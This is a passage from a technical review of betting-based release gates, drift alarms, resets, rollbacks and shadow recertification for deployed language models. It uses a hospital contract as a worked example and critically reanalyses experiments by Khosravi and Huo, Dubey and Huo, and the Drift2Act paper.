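| Betting, rule of Timans and colleagues | 76.4% | 242 | 3.2% |
| Running-risk test | 56.0% | 545 | 0.9% |
| CUSUM, told the new miss rate | 91.7% | 156 | 19–27% |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, told the new miss rate | 93.6% | 156 | 19–27% |

Dubey and Huo gave the last two monitors the miss rate after the change, which no operator would have. They also set the alarm thresholds for a 5% false-alarm probability over 5,000 questions, which is why the false-alarm figures are higher at 20,000. None of the other monitors was best on every measure.

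A test for any change in the scores was much worse than the betting monitor at telling harmful changes from harmless ones. When Dubey and Huo altered the scores in three ways that left every miss the same, the test raised alarms on 14%, 96% and 97% of streams, compared with 0.3% for the betting monitor.

The guarantee an operator needs depends on what the alarm is for. A false reset releases no bad answers, but it reduces coverage. In the worked example's first epoch, it leads to about 169 gated rounds without releases. For a reset trigger, it is therefore enough to limit the average frequency of false alarms. An operator can even trigger at a wealth of 5 instead of 20, which takes about 26 rounds in the ideal case above. An alarm used as proof that a supplier broke its contract needs a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

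### Validity of a triggered reset

The earlier proof that the error shares add up to δ used epoch boundaries fixed in advance. A boundary that depends on the data is also safe if the decision to reset uses only what the operator has already seen, the new evidence comes only from later rounds, and the operator assigns the new epoch its share of δ before those rounds begin. The proof below adapts Dubey and Huo's proof for restarting alarm processes.

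1. Let epoch j begin just after round τ_j, where τ_j may depend on anything up to that round. At that point the operator fixes the epoch's share δ_j, such that all the shares add up to at most δ however the deployment unfolds.
2. Take everything up to round τ_j as given. All the new bets are on verdicts that nobody has seen yet, so the earlier argument applies within the epoch. With a bar of m/δ_j for each of the m thresholds, the chance of a false crossing is at most δ_j. Ending the epoch early, for any reason, can only reduce the number of crossings.
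3. Over all epochs, the chance of a false crossing is at most the average of δ_1 + δ_2 + …, which is at most δ.

If there is a drift budget, it has to cover the new epoch from its first round.

This proof doesn't depend on the quality of the trigger, so Brier error, CUSUM or a doctor's complaint would all work. Dubey and Huo likewise note that any statistic of past scores may trigger their refreshes without needing its own error budget. But every reset uses up a share of δ, even after a false alarm. Under the published schedule, an operator who resets every week faces a bar of about 1.3 million in the 52nd epoch, and certification then takes about 384 gated rounds at the best stake. At 100 gated rounds a week, no epoch would last long enough for certification.

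### Why the restart can't be backdated

The proof fails at its second step if, after an update, an operator looks back through the verdicts and counts the evidence from where performance seems to have improved. The operator would be choosing that starting point already knowing how the bets turned out.

Suppose a single threshold has δ = 0.05, so the wealth must reach 20 to certify it, and its true failure rate is 22% against a limit of 20%. At a stake of 0.625, each pass multiplies the wealth by 1.125, so 26 passes in a row raise it from 1 to above 20. An operator who may choose the starting point afterwards can certify the threshold as soon as any 26 consecutive gated answers have passed. Certification is then certain to happen eventually, and takes at most about 2,900 gated rounds on average. If the starting point is fixed in advance, the chance of ever certifying the threshold is at most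 5%.

Choosing the best of many starting points is equivalent to running a separate test from each one. It is valid if the operator divides the allowed error among all of them beforehand, which is why a mixture of gamblers with different start dates is valid. The wealth can also be computed after an epoch has begun, as long as the epoch's start, error share and staking rule were fixed in advance. For example, if the operator fixed all three on Monday for an epoch starting with Tuesday's update, the wealth can be computed on Friday.

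The same restriction applies to calibration data. Dubey and Huo show that an operator who decides to refresh a system can't in general certify the new version on the most recent labelled questions, because the results on those questions may have prompted the decision. Using them would be allowed only if the timing, the choice of version and the certificate's settings were all independent of those questions, which isn't the case when a controller reacts to the monitor.

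### Evidence of safety and evidence of harm

Khosravi and Huo set the wealth back to 1 at every reset, while Dubey and Huo advise operators never to reset it. The two papers use almost the same betting process but test opposite hypotheses.

A certificate requires positive evidence that a threshold is safe. Updating the model can make the old evidence irrelevant, and keeping the wealth accumulated before the update would mean certifying the new model on the basis of the old model's successes.

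An alarm rejects the hypothesis that every version stayed within its limit, so it requires evidence that the system *has been* unsafe. Evidence of a breach by an earlier version remains relevant after an update, because the update doesn't undo the breach. If several successive versions are slightly unsafe, the evidence from each adds up. A reset would discard this combined evidence, and when updates are frequent, each version's record is too short to provide enough evidence on its own.

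An operator of a release gate should therefore run an evidence process for each threshold alongside an alarm process for the answers actually released. At each reset, the operator restarts the evidence for every threshold but keeps the alarm process running.

### The composition theorem

Dubey and Huo's alarm process has to cope with a limit that changes from version to version. They certify each version's miss rate on fresh questions and call the resulting upper bound its allowance. Let b_t be the allowance in force at question t, and let M_t be 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The wealth starts at 1 and follows

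E_t = E_{t−1} · (1 + λ_t · (M_t − b_t)),

with a stake between 0 and 1/b_t. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/δ_e. If no version with a correct certificate exceeds its allowance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ_e + δ_cal, where δ_cal is the total error probability of all the certificates. The number of updates can be unlimited, and each may depend on everything that came before.

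The proof uses an imaginary second gambler who places the same bets but loses everything as soon as a version with a wrong certificate goes into service. While all certificates so far are correct, the miss rate is at most b_t, so the expected multiplier is at most 1. After a wrong certificate, the second gambler's wealth stays at zero. This wealth therefore can't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ_e is at most δ_e. The two gamblers' wealth differs only if some certificate is wrong, which has probability at most δ_cal.

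Dubey and Huo show that when the operator's decisions depend on outcomes, a proof can't simply consider only the cases where every certificate is correct and apply Ville's inequality to those. Suppose δ_e = 0.05, the first question has a miss probability of exactly 5%, and a miss takes the wealth straight to 20. After a miss, the operator keeps the version in service. Otherwise the operator issues another certificate, which has a 5% chance of being wrong. Keeping only the cases where every certificate is correct removes some of the cases without a miss and none of those with one. The alarm probability among the remaining cases is therefore 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 · 0.95), or about 5.25%, slightly above the 5% that Ville's inequality would allow.

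A release gate needs only a simpler form of the theorem. Its allowance is the contract's limit α, which the operator knows without calibration, so δ_cal is zero and the false-alarm probability is at most δ_e. An alarm about a wrongly certified threshold is a true alarm. An operator who has promised only α + ν should use α + ν as the allowance.

### What restarts cost an alarm

Restarting an alarm process is valid if each new process gets its own share of δ_e, but Dubey and Huo found that it can greatly reduce the chance of detection. In one simulation, the operator refreshed the system every 100 questions, and after 500 questions the miss rate rose to 0.04 above the allowance. The process without restarts detected this within 5,000 questions in 99.9% of runs, with a median delay of 1,254 questions. With a restart at every refresh, detection fell to 0.6% of runs when each share was inversely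 proportional to the square of the restart's number, and to 4.5% when the operator declared the number of restarts in advance and split δ_e equally.

The loss comes from cutting the evidence into short pieces. With a known allowance of 0.15, a true miss rate of 0.19 and δ_e = 0.025, log-wealth grows by about 0.0059 per question at the best stake, so 100 questions add 0.59 on average. A process that never resets has to reach a log-wealth of ln 40, or 3.7, which takes roughly 630 questions from a wealth of 1. The first process to restart after the change has to reach about 7.8 with shrinking shares, or 7.7 with equal shares, within 100 questions. Dubey and Huo calculate that even with a known allowance, no staking rule could raise detection above 0.122 with shrinking shares or 0.524 with equal shares.

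Restarts do less damage when epochs are longer. The next table gives the share of runs with a detection, and the median delay where it matters for the comparison. For the first row, the detection window was the 5,000 questions after the change. For the other rows, it was 20,000.

| Refresh interval, time of change, excess | Staking rule | Never reset | Restart, shrinking shares | Restart, equal shares |
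|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, after 500, 0.04 | Mixed memories and start dates | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.045 |
| 1,000, after 50,000, 0.04 | Mixed memories and start dates | 0.998 | 0.270 | 0.906 |
| 1,000, after 50,000, 0.04 | Based on all past outcomes | 0 | 0.269 | 0.910 |
| 1,000, after 50,000, 0.08, from near the allowance | Mixed memories and start dates | 0.997 (886) | 0.997 (777) | 0.998 (530) |

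The third row seriously weakens the advice never to reset. After 50,000 safe questions, a gambler whose stake depended on the whole record never raised an alarm, while restarted versions of the same gambler often did. Keeping the wealth helps only if the staking rule can respond to recent failures. In the last row, both kinds of restart were faster because the change was large and coincided with a refresh, so a new process started just as the change occurred.

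An operator can get the benefit of restarts by starting a new gambler at each refresh, with the share of the money that a restart would have received, and letting the earlier gamblers keep what they have. If a restarted process with share δ_m would reach its bar of 1/δ_m, then the matching gambler, who starts with δ_m/δ_e of the money, brings the total to at least 1/δ_e, which is the combined process's bar. The combined process therefore never raises an alarm later than the restarts would. Dubey and Huo checked this on more than three million restart alarms in the simulations and found no exception.

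Suppose the failure rate among the hospital's released answers doubles from the 5% cap to 10% after a year of weekly updates. At the best stake, log-wealth grows by about 0.021 per released answer, or 2.1 a week at 100 releases. With δ_e = 0.05, a process that restarts every week needs a log-wealth of 11.4 to raise an alarm by its 52nd restart, so it would almost never raise one. In a mixture with a new gambler each week, the gambler who starts in week 52 needs about 530 answers to raise the alarm alone. That takes a little over five weeks, during which about 53 bad answers reach users.

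## Recertifying after a reset

A reset leaves the gate with no certified threshold, so the system stops releasing answers until it certifies a threshold again. In the worked example, with a 20% limit and a true failure rate of 10%, this takes about 207 gated rounds in the second epoch at the best stake. During those rounds, the gate withholds about 186 answers that would have passed the verifier and 21 that would have failed. An operator can avoid the interruption by going back to an older model or certifying the new one before putting it into service.

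### Withholding everything

While the gate is closed, the model still has to answer every question and the verifier still has to check every answer, because the new evidence comes from those verdicts. Khosravi and Huo mention a variant that reduces the number of checks by verifying only released answers. No answers are released just after a reset, so an operator using this variant would never reopen the gate.

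The theory doesn't specify what users get instead of a released answer. Khosravi and Huo's bound counts only released answers, so the fallback could be a clinician, a fixed message or another model. But answers released from an uncertified backup model would still count towards the hospital's contract. A clinician is safer but takes staff time. If 200 questions arrive each week and half of the answers normally pass the gate, clinicians usually handle the other 100. With a 5% cap and a true failure rate of 2.5%, they would have to handle all 200 for about nine and a half weeks after the first reset, or 950 extra questions in total.

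### Going back to a certified checkpoint

Restoring an older certified model takes effect at once, and Dubey and Huo list it as one way to avoid waiting for a new certificate. It needs no new labels, and it uses no more of the error probability δ, because the operator has already set aside a share for that certificate. The operator has to restore the model, the scoring rule and the threshold together.

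To roll back to a checkpoint, an operator needs a certificate that describes that checkpoint. If the model kept training while the wealth grew, the crossing shows only that the threshold was safe under at least one version, and extending this to the others requires the drift budget. An alarm suggests that the budget was wrong, and if it was, the operator no longer knows which versions were safe. A version that stayed fixed from the first bet to the crossing doesn't have this problem, so an operator who wants to be able to roll back should freeze a version from time to time and certify it.

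Rolling back undoes a change in the model but not a change in the questions. In the earlier example, released answers to routine questions fail 5% of the time and answers to rare ones 30%. If rare questions grow from 20% to 70% of the released answers, the failure rate rises from 10% to 22.5% even though the model hasn't changed, and an older checkpoint may do no better. The operator can run the old checkpoint on the questions that led to the alarm. If it fails on few of them, the update probably caused the alarm. This test can't count as a new certificate, because the operator picked the questions after seeing the results on them.

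### Certifying the new model before the switch

Dubey and Huo also describe certifying a new model in shadow. The old model keeps serving users while the new one answers the same questions without showing users its answers, and the operator switches once the new certificate is complete. In a simulation with 100 refreshes per run, using the same questions for both models did not push the error rate above the 2.5% allowance. At least one certificate was wrong in 2.45% or 2.50% of runs, depending on the block size.

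The table applies this to the hospital's three-year contract, under the same assumptions as the earlier table on deployment frequency. The first version has no predecessor, so the hospital still has no certificate while it certifies that version.

| New version every | Time with a certificate, certifying after deployment | Time with a certificate, certifying in shadow | Average number of versions in shadow |
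|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 0% | 91% | 13.4 |
| Quarter | 21% | 93% | 0.8 |
| Half-year | 64% | 94% | 0.4 |
| Year | 84% | 95% | 0.2 |

Weekly versions become possible, but the hospital would have to run about 13 extra models on every question, and each version would be three months old when it entered service. Quarterly versions usually need at most one extra model.

The certificate's epoch has to begin with the first shadow question, so with quarterly versions the drift budget must cover changes in the mix of questions over about 23 weeks instead of 13. The operator also has to choose the candidate and its share of δ before that first question. Dubey and Huo certify on a block of fixed size, so the operator can't stop early when the results look good, whereas a betting test can stop as soon as the wealth crosses the bar.

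An alarm casts doubt on the model in service. Dubey and Huo's method lets that model keep serving while the replacement runs in shadow, but the hospital's contract doesn't allow that. The hospital could instead go back to a certified checkpoint, then certify the repaired model in shadow.

### Asking old questions again

Verdicts on the old model's answers are not reliable evidence about the new model, but the operator can ask the new model old questions. In Khosravi and Huo's timing test, a 7-billion-parameter model took about 17 seconds to write an answer, and verification took 59 microseconds. The hospital needs 1,900 questions to get 950 gated answers. At that speed, sampling five answers to each question would take about 45 hours, while getting the same number of questions from live traffic would take nine and a half weeks.

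These questions must not have influenced the new model or the decision to reset. As one source, Dubey and Huo suggest labelled questions on which the alarm process places no bets. The hospital could set aside one question in five at random and keep the verdicts out of training and monitoring. Collecting 1,900 at 40 a week would take almost 11 months, and the drift budget would have to cover changes in the mix of questions since the first one arrived. The stored questions can be used only once, because if the new model fails its test and the operator trains another in response, they have influenced that model.

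### Checking only some answers

When the verifier is itself a language model, checking an answer can take as much compute as writing it. Khosravi and Huo therefore allow the operator to verify a random fraction of answers. To keep the proof valid, they modify the betting test by multiplying each increment by an indicator that is 1 if the operator checks the answer and 0 otherwise. The operator fixes the probability of a check before the question arrives. The expected increment keeps its sign, so the wealth of an unsafe threshold still can't grow on average.

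The next table shows what happened in their experiment. The number of verdicts is the checking rate times the number of rounds.

| Share of rounds checked | Rounds to first certification | Verdicts used | Runs that exceeded the risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 70 | 1 of 20 |
| 10% | 705 | about 70 | 6 of 20 |

The delay grew tenfold, as the theory predicts, but certification took the same number of verdicts, so sparse checking saves no verdicts while the gate is closed. It makes more sense to check every answer after a reset and lower the checking rate once a threshold is certified.

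The rise from one run to six is worrying but uncertain. If the runs were independent, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time. These counts also use a stricter criterion than the theorem, which allows the running risk to exceed the limit by a margin that accounts for chance.

A low checking rate also slows the alarm. In the ideal case from the worked example, the alarm process detects a jump to a 35% failure rate after 49 gated rounds, during which 17 bad answers reach users. Checking one answer in ten would raise these figures to about 490 rounds and 170 bad answers.

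### The cost of fresh labels

Labels are most expensive when people have to supply them. Dubey and Huo's system needs the correct answer to every calibration question, and each certificate needs a fresh block of questions. The certified bound on the miss rate loosens slowly from one attempt to the next with blocks of 1,000 questions, but much faster with blocks of 100. The table also shows how often their monitor detected, within 5,000 questions, that the miss rate had risen to 20% (the target was 10%). The median delay is in brackets.

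| Attempt | Bound, blocks of 100 | Bound, blocks of 1,000 | Detected, blocks of 100 | Detected, blocks of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.172 | 0.121 | 14.5% | 100% (197) |
| 5 | 0.218 | 0.133 | 0% | 99.9% (501) |
| 20 | 0.251 | 0.141 | 0% | 99.8% (772) |
| 100 | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0% | 99.9% (1,090) |

With blocks of 100, the bound reaches twice the target by the third attempt. A miss rate of 20% is then within the bound, so the monitor correctly raises no alarm, but the certificate is of little use.

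Large blocks use up labels quickly if the operator collects them separately. In one simulation, a controller that attempted a new certificate about every 850 questions, and discarded some of the results, needed about 7,100 calibration labels to serve 6,000 questions. In another, the operator recertified after every declared change to a component, but 70% of those changes were harmless.

Shadow certification removes most of this extra labelling, because the labels collected for monitoring also serve for calibration. Over 20 refreshes with blocks of 1,000, it reduced the extra labels from 21,000 to the 1,000 used for the first block. When Dubey and Huo labelled every question, monitoring alone took about 42,000 labels, so the total fell by about a third, from 63,000 to 43,000.

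They also tested what happens when all the questions move to topics that the sites' documents don't cover. With shadow blocks, 5.6% of later questions were handled by a configuration whose miss rate was above its bound, compared with 30.6% when calibration questions still came from the old topics. Labelling only one question in ten hardly changed the share for shadow blocks, but each block took ten times as long to fill, and the number of affected questions per run rose from 444 to 4,380.

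### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on what went wrong. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a controller, Drift2Act, that chooses the repair automatically. It uses unlabelled data to identify the likely cause of a problem and a small labelled sample to decide whether the system may keep serving.

Drift2Act keeps a probability for each of four situations: no drift, a change in the inputs (covariate drift), a change in which answers are right (concept drift), and a change confined to a subgroup. At each step it compares the latest 256 inputs with 2,048 from a stable period, using the model's internal representations, its uncertainty and, where labels exist, its calibration. It then multiplies each probability by a weight for how well these signals fit that situation, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the probabilities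 are 70% for no drift and 10% for each kind of drift, and the weights are 0.1 for no drift, 0.6 for covariate drift, 0.2 for concept drift and 0.1 for subgroup drift. The new probabilities are about 44% for no drift and 38% for covariate drift.

A table then gives the expected gain from each repair in each situation, estimated from simulated drift. A gain of 1 means a 10-point reduction in the error rate. Under covariate drift, briefly adapting the model to unlabelled inputs has a gain of 0.70, and recalibrating its confidence has a gain of 0.35. Under concept drift, adaptation has a gain of 0.30, and requesting labels has a gain of 0.75. Averaged over the probabilities in the example, the gain is 0.34 for adaptation and 0.22 for recalibration. Adaptation has a cost of 1 unit and recalibration a cost of 0.2, so recalibration is the better of the two if the operator counts each unit of cost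 as more than 0.16 units of gain.

These repairs are available only while the risk certificate is within the limit. To compute the certificate, the controller requests labels for a random sample from a window of 1,024 recent cases and adds a margin for sampling error to the sample's error rate. If the result exceeds the limit, the system abstains or hands cases to a person. It also schedules a rollback, which costs 1.5 units. If the last rollback was under 400 steps ago, it schedules retraining instead, which costs 12 units and can happen at most once every 800 steps.

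Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, in a stream that moved from one hospital to another. The limit on the error rate was 20%, and labels arrived 50 steps late.

| Method | Total cost | Steps over the limit | Steps to recover | Lowest accuracy in any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 | 71% |
| Adapt constantly | 58.0 | 3 | 74 | 79% |
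| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 | 77% |
| Abstain when uncertain | 9.8 | 14 | 160 | 74% |
| Drift2Act without the certificate | 18.7 | 7 | 98 | 78% |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 81% |

Drift2Act exceeded the limit for one step on DomainNet, a set of drawings and photographs of objects, and for none on a synthetic image stream or a stream of Amazon reviews. Without the certificate, the counts were 11, 8 and 6, respectively. On Camelyon17, cutting the label budget from 3,000 to 1,000 lengthened recovery from 62 to 86 steps and led to two steps over the limit.

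These results don't fit the published method. At step t, the margin for a sample of n labels is

√(ln(π²n²/(6δ_t)) / (2n)), where δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²).

The published settings allow at most 64 labels per sample. With 64 labels and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.31 at the first step and grows at every later step. The certificate would exceed the 20% limit even if all 64 predictions were correct, so the system would always abstain. Getting the margin below 0.20 at the first step would take 180 labels. Yet Drift2Act reportedly intervened on only 10% of the steps where the system was already safe, so the experiments can't have used this formula with these settings.

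Two columns of the results also conflict. Lamaakal and colleagues define recovery time as the number of steps from the start of drift until the risk is within the limit. A method that never exceeds the limit should therefore have a recovery time of 0, but the table gives 62. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but the figures are weak evidence for the certificate.

Even with enough labels, the certificate describes the average error in a past window. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 35%, that average passes 20% only after about 410 new cases enter the window. The paper's certificate for selective risk is also loose, because it divides an upper bound on the share of cases that are released failures by a lower bound on coverage. For a sample of 1,000 answers with 400 released, 40 of them failures, this gives a bound of 45% at the first step, while an exact binomial bound for a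 single check gives about 13%.

An operator of a release gate could still use Drift2Act's guess about the cause to pick a repair, and leave the decision to release answers to the betting test. A repair that changes the model or the score would need a new certificate, unless the current drift budget covers the change.

### Recovery without a guarantee

A new certificate limits the chance of reopening the gate at an unsafe threshold, but nothing guarantees that the gate will reopen. If the repaired model fails too often at every threshold, the gate should stay closed. Bounds on certification time apply only to thresholds that are safe by some margin. Dubey and Huo state that their theorem doesn't guarantee recovery after an alarm.

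The operator also needs a way to notice if the repair fails. An alarm process that has already crossed its bar can't signal a second breach, so the operator has to start a new one with its own share of the alarm's error probability. That share is best set aside at the start of the deployment.

In Dubey and Huo's simulations, recovery was common when calibration used current questions. After the questions moved to an uncovered topic, their controller refreshed the system in 98.5% of runs, with a median delay of 582 questions. A configuration above its certified bound served 10.3% of questions, compared with 43.5% when the calibration questions still came from the old topics.

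## What experiments on changing models show

Nearly all the experimental evidence about release gates on models in training comes from Khosravi and Huo. They tested their method, Conformal Selective Acting, on stored answers from models that never changed, on answers from models they fine-tuned between rounds, and on stored answers in deliberately difficult orders. They counted no violations in any test. Only the second test used changing models, and its answers reached the gate in an order that hid most of the change.

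### Eight benchmarks with fixed models

The eight benchmarks cover medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics, with 565 to 2,880 test questions each. Khosravi and Huo built each stream by going through the same stored answers 30 times in shuffled order. They built ten streams per benchmark for each of six risk limits between 5% and 30%, 480 in total. The table shows only the risk limit they highlight for each benchmark. The last three columns give the share of answers released, then the share of released answers that failed.

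| Benchmark | Failure rate of all answers | Limit | Conformal Selective Acting | Learn then Test | Weighted conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 31.5% | 20% | 39.4%, 11.4% | 24.3%, 6.9% | 56.5%, 17.2% |
| PubMedQA | 23.9% | 20% | 63.5%, 15.1% | none released | 81.9%, 18.8% |
| TAT-QA | 25.7% | 20% | 49.9%, 8.2% | 50.1%, 8.2% | 52.2%, 8.7% |
| MedNLI | 21.0% | 20% | 28.9%, 6.7% | 66.6%, 11.4% | 92.5%, 18.3% |
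| GSM8K | 5.0% | 5% | 71.7%, 2.6% | 9.0%, 0.3% | 97.6%, 4.4% |
| HEAD-QA | 26.0% | 20% | 62.2%, 16.2% | none released | 75.7%, 18.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.0% | 10% | 56.2%, 7.8% | none released | 97.8%, 9.3% |
| CaseHOLD | 34.0% | 25% | 49.8%, 20.3% | 15.0%, 7.8% | 53.8%, 22.4% |

Barber and colleagues' weighted method released more on every benchmark, but its running risk exceeded the limit in 142 of the 480 streams. Conformal risk control never exceeded the limit, but it released nothing in 26 of the 48 combinations of benchmark and limit.

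Conformal Selective Acting also released nothing in 15 of the 48 combinations. At the hospital's 5% limit, it released answers on only one benchmark, GSM8K, where the model fails just 5% of the time without a gate. On TAT-QA, it released nothing at a 10% limit, even though the gate's failure rate was 8.2% and a valid threshold therefore existed. Khosravi and Huo attribute the lack of releases to there being no valid threshold, but on TAT-QA the cause was that the method bet too cautiously. With their settings, the published stake would need about 13,000 gated rounds to certify the threshold, and the stream supplied about 8,500. The best stake would need about 2,600.

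### Five models trained between rounds

In each round of the live tests, a model answered 100 new questions. Khosravi and Huo trained a LoRA adapter on its correct attempts before the next round, an approach called expert iteration. The five runs produced 10,300 answers in total. The next table adds how many of the 20 replications Khosravi and Huo count as violations.

| Benchmark and base model | Answers generated | Failure rate of all answers | Limit | Conformal Selective Acting | Learn then Test | Adaptive conformal inference | One fixed threshold |
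|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 800 | 51.2% | 40% | 53.3%, 32.2%; 0 | 6.2%, 23.4%; 0 | 78.5%, 44.0%; 20 | 63.5%, 34.6%; 12 |
| MedQA, Med42-8B | 2,000 | 28.7% | 25% | 52.0%, 19.8%; 0 | 14.2%, 4.8%; 0 | 91.4%, 26.0%; 20 | 76.8%, 22.5%; 2 |
| HEAD-QA, Med42-8B | 4,000 | 28.5% | 30% | 90.9%, 27.2%; 0 | 37.8%, 11.0%; 0 | 99.9%, 28.4%; 0 | 82.3%, 24.0%; 0 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.2-3B | 2,000 | 19.0% | 15% | 64.7%, 10.1%; 0 | 62.0%, 8.1%; 0 | 90.7%, 15.6%; 20 | 90.7%, 17.1%; 20 |
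| CaseHOLD, Saul-7B | 1,500 | 38.3% | 35% | 59.7%, 28.5%; 0 | 26.4%, 11.4%; 0 | 93.0%, 36.1%; 20 | 66.1%, 28.4%; 0 |

Conformal Selective Acting is the only method here that released at least half of the answers in every run without a counted violation, but two of the five runs were easy. On HEAD-QA, the limit was above the model's overall failure rate, so a gate that released everything would have finished within it. When Khosravi and Huo lowered that limit to 25% or 20%, their method released nothing. On CaseHOLD, a fixed threshold with no guarantee released more answers at almost the same failure rate, also without a violation.

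The low failure rates for Learn then Test are probably an artefact of averaging. On the live CaseHOLD run, conformal risk control, Learn then Test and a third offline method, ConfFact, released 9.9%, 26.4% and 33.0% of answers, with failure rates of 4.3%, 11.4% and 14.3%. Those figures are almost exactly 3/20, 8/20 and 10/20 of a 66% release rate and a 28.6% failure rate. All three methods probably used much the same threshold in some replications and released nothing in the others, and the averages count a refusal as zero risk. If so, Learn then Test had low failure rates because it found a threshold less often, not because it was more cautious than Conformal Selective Acting when it released answers.

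The 100 live replications without a violation are also weaker evidence than 100 independent ones would be, because the 20 replications for each of the five models reuse one training run and one set of answers. With 95% confidence, 100 independent replications without a violation would put the probability of a violation below about 3%, but five independent runs would only put it below about 45%.

### What shuffling removes

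Live runs of 800 to 4,000 answers were too short for the comparison, so Khosravi and Huo extended each stream to five times its length by making five shuffled passes through the saved answers. Shuffling mixes answers from the first version of the model with answers from the last, so each part of the stream has about the same average failure rate even if training changed that rate.

Shuffling the answers can hide a serious failure. In the earlier example, an update halfway through 2,000 gated rounds raises the failure rate from 10% to 35%. In the original order, the method keeps its certificate and releases about 350 failing answers after the update. In shuffled order, the failure rate is about 22.5% throughout, so the threshold will probably never qualify. The gate then withholds every answer, and the test records no violation.

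Repeating answers causes a separate problem, because the wealth process counts each repeat as new evidence. On MATH, the gate released about 2,130 answers per replication, but 53% of the 800 distinct answers is only about 430. If a threshold's true failure rate is exactly at the limit, about half of all finite sets of questions will show a lower rate by chance, and enough passes over such a set will push the wealth past any bar. Replications on the same set can't expose this error, because they measure the risk on the same questions.

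The live tests therefore show that the method works on a mixture of answers from several versions of a model, but not that a certificate stays valid after an update. Every live run used a drift budget of zero and the algorithm that never resets, and none of the paper's tables covers the version with resets. Khosravi and Huo also didn't include an update that they knew to be harmful, so the live runs didn't test whether the procedure can handle one.

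### How the tables count violations

In most of the tables, a violation means that the running risk exceeds the limit at some point after the first 500 releases. Some allowance is reasonable because the running risk fluctuates a lot when there are few releases, but at 100 releases a week, the hospital would take five weeks to reach 500. If 25 of its first 100 released answers failed and the next 400 all passed, the early failures would have breached the contract, even though the running risk would be back down to 5% when counting began.

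The MATH table uses a looser definition, counting a violation only when the running risk exceeds the limit plus an allowance for chance. At a 40% limit, Conformal Selective Acting has no violations, although its running risk peaked at 57.7%. The fixed threshold has 12 violations, even with a lower peak risk of 44.4%.

A single allowance can't easily explain both counts. It would have to be at least 17.7 percentage points after 500 releases to cover the excess there. If it shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of releases, as the caption indicates, it would still be about 7.9 points after 2,540 releases, the average total for the fixed threshold. That would also have covered the fixed threshold's excess of 4.4 points.

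The peaks don't fit the caption either, which says they exclude the first 500 releases. The policy of releasing everything provides a check, because 410 of the 800 saved answers fail. After 500 releases in random order, its running risk should be 51.25%, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, but the table gives a peak of 59.3%, almost six standard deviations higher. The peaks probably include earlier releases. If so, the 57.7% could come from a short bad start or from an unsafe certified threshold, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

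The violation count is even less informative at a 20% limit on MATH, where Conformal Selective Acting released an average of 172 of 4,000 answers (4.3%). If counting starts after 500 releases, it never started in a typical replication, so a result of no violations was almost guaranteed.

### Reordered questions

The third set of tests kept the models fixed and changed the order of the questions, for example by putting easy ones before hard ones. It covered twelve combinations of order and limit on MedQA and four on GSM8K, each run ten times.

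| Method | Streams over the limit, of 160 | Combinations with nothing released, of 16 | Mean failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 | 3.2% |
| Conformal risk control | 36 | 9 | 4.2% |
| Learn then Test | 40 | 10 | 6.8% |
| Weighted conformal | 99 | 0 | 11.0% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 135 | 0 | 13.7% |
| One fixed threshold | 136 | 0 | 16.0% |

The method released nothing in 9 of the 16 combinations in this table, which contradicts the abstract's claim that it "satisfies both pathwise validity and non-refusing deployment on every cell". It had also released nothing on MedQA at limits of 5% and 10% in the fixed-model tests, and those two limits would account for eight of the nine refusals here. The mean failure rate of 3.2% counts each refusal as zero. Over the seven combinations where the method released answers, the mean is about 7.3%.

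Learn then Test and conformal risk control refused about as often as the method that gathered evidence on the live stream, but they exceeded the limit in about a quarter of the streams. This happened because they set their thresholds once from calibration data, and the live questions then came in a different mix. Gathering evidence on the live stream avoided that error.

Three of the 12 MedQA combinations used ordinary random order, so only 13 of the 16 combinations were adverse. In those 13, Khosravi and Huo sorted the questions by the model's confidence score and then rearranged them. This changes how many easy and hard questions arrive at a given time, but every answer keeps its score and its verdict, both of which a model update can change. The test therefore covers a change in the mix of questions but not the changes that come from training.

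### The untested 5% limit

The lowest limit in any live run was 15%, three times the hospital's cap. In Khosravi and Huo's MedQA run, the method released 52% of answers at a 25% limit, although 28.7% of all answers failed. This disproves their claim that no valid method can release answers when the model's overall failure rate exceeds the limit.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that if a share μ of all answers fails, a gate must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all answers to keep the failure rate among those it releases at or below α. The live HEAD-QA model has a failure rate of 28.5%, so a 5% limit requires withholding at least 24.7% of its answers. Out of 1,000 answers, a score that separated good from bad perfectly would let the gate release all 715 good ones and about 38 bad ones. The limit is therefore achievable in principle, but only with a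 score that comes close to that separation.

The score in the live runs was much cruder because it was the share of five attempts that disagreed with the majority, which can take at most five values. The strictest possible gate releases only unanimous answers, and if more than 5% of those fail, no threshold meets the hospital's limit. Even if only 2.5% fail, certifying the gate with the published stake takes about 9,100 gated rounds, more than twice the number of answers in the longest live run.

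### Replications and related work

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or critique of these experiments. Khosravi and Huo repeated the MedQA and GSM8K tests with a distilled DeepSeek model and again counted no violations, but that model was also fixed. According to the paper, the public repository contains the code and summary results but not the raw outputs of each replication or the trained adapters, so anyone who wants to test the live answers in their original order would have to generate them again. This would be a modest project, since the reported running times add up to 79 hours on a single GPU.

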